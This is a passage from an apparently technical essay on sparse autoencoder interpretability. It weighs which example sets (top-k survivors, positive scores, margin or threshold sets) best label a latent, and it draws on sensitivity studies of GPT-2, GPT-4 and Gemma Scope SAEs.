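The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing small activations, since the two kinds of SAE learned different encoders. A cleaner test would be to label random inputs where a latent made the top k and random inputs where the same latent was outranked, then compare how coherent each group is. We would also expect lower precision if higher-ranked latents sometimes kept a latent from firing on text that matches its pattern, although the study doesn't examine this.

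Observations of the most frequently active latents in GPT-2 small suggest that top-k selection can remove too much for one latent and too little for another. One latent, active on about 40% of tokens, fires more strongly later in the text, and another, active on about 35%, fires more strongly earlier. Gao and colleagues think that top-k probably cuts off the lower values of both latents. Those values may be as meaningful as the higher ones.

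A third latent marks the first token, where its output is typically between 14.6 and 14.8. It fires on about 30% of all tokens, mostly at much lower values with no visible pattern. Gao and colleagues attribute these weaker activations to interference. A threshold of 10 would keep the first tokens and remove most of the others. Even with top-k, many random activations in the GPT-4 SAEs didn't fit a single meaning.

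A stronger argument for the surviving set is that the reconstruction contains only the latents that fire. Deleting the rain latent on input 2 doesn't change the reconstruction, because the latent's output was already zero, but a label based on positive scores would lead a researcher to expect an effect there. The purity gains from the off-support penalty likewise describe only the images on which latents fire.

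In practice, the positive-score set would also work badly with pipelines that sample evenly from ten parts of the activation range. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes this sampling as a way to cover both weak and strong activations. In the example with 500,000 positive scores and 10,000 firings, the latent would fire on at most a fifth of the inputs even in the top tenth.

### The case for a wider set

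The surviving set shows where a latent fires, but not how often it fails to fire on similar inputs. Tian and colleagues tested for these misses. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating excerpts (the ten strongest and five from a sample weighted by strength) and asked for ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

The model received no label, because a bad label could lead it to write texts that rightly fail to activate the latent. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many labels were too general.

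In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the newly generated texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind check, human raters judged 79% of the 62 texts that failed to activate their latents indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 genuine activating texts. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from the latent rather than the generated text.

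These results show that a latent can have a good label and still fail to fire on many inputs that fit it, but they don't show that competition from other latents causes this. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so other latents can't keep a latent from firing. Plain ReLU SAEs were among the least sensitive types in the study, and counting every input with a positive score would add no examples for them, because the latent already fires on all of those inputs.

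The study also included top-k SAEs but measured only whether their latents fired. Suppose a top-k latent fires on six of ten new texts, falls just below the cutoff on three and has a closed gate on one. Including the margin set would raise its sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.9. But a looser rule almost always finds more texts, so the analyst should also count how many unrelated texts enter the margin set. If their number rises as sharply, the higher sensitivity only reflects a less selective rule.

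The sample favours reliable latents too. Tian and colleagues left out latents that had too few examples or that often stopped firing when their examples were shortened to about 20 tokens. This excluded 35% of latents on average in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. In a top-k SAE, shortening a text also changes the other latents' pre-top-k activations, so some of the excluded latents may have fallen out of the top k because others outranked them on the shorter text.

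### Choosing a set for the purpose

To explain a reconstruction, the analyst should choose a latent's examples using the same selection rule the SAE used to produce that reconstruction. For per-input top-k, the examples are the inputs on which the latent survives top-k. For a BatchTopK SAE running with a global threshold, they are the inputs on which the latent's activation exceeds the threshold. Survivors from BatchTopK training batches are a poor basis for a lasting label, because whether a latent survives on an input depends on what else is in the batch.

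A reasonable way to name a latent is to draft the label from survivors across the whole activation range, then test it on inputs just below the cutoff. If these inputs fit the label about as often as the weakest survivors do, the cutoff probably separates inputs that share a concept, and the label should cover both groups. If the fit drops sharply at the cutoff, there is little reason to include the inputs below it. For the rain latent, input 2 would be weaker evidence against the spelling explanation than "snow" would, because "rain" fits both the spelling and weather explanations.

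A threshold set whose threshold comes from labelled data is usually the most suitable for detecting a concept. Gao and colleagues used a similar method to check whether their SAEs had learned 61 known distinctions, such as the sentiment of a review. For each distinction, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each latent's score before the top-k selection and kept the best latent. Because each regression has a single score as input, fitting it amounts to finding the score at which the concept becomes more likely than not. They didn't repeat the test with the latents' outputs after the selection, so it doesn't show how much the scores below the cutoff contributed.

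The SAE's own threshold controls how many latents fire, so there is no particular reason to use it to choose a latent's examples. With a threshold of 2.9, an analyst would find all four texts about rain among the eight inputs above, with "snow" as the only false alarm. But the analyst needs the labels to find that value and new inputs to check it.
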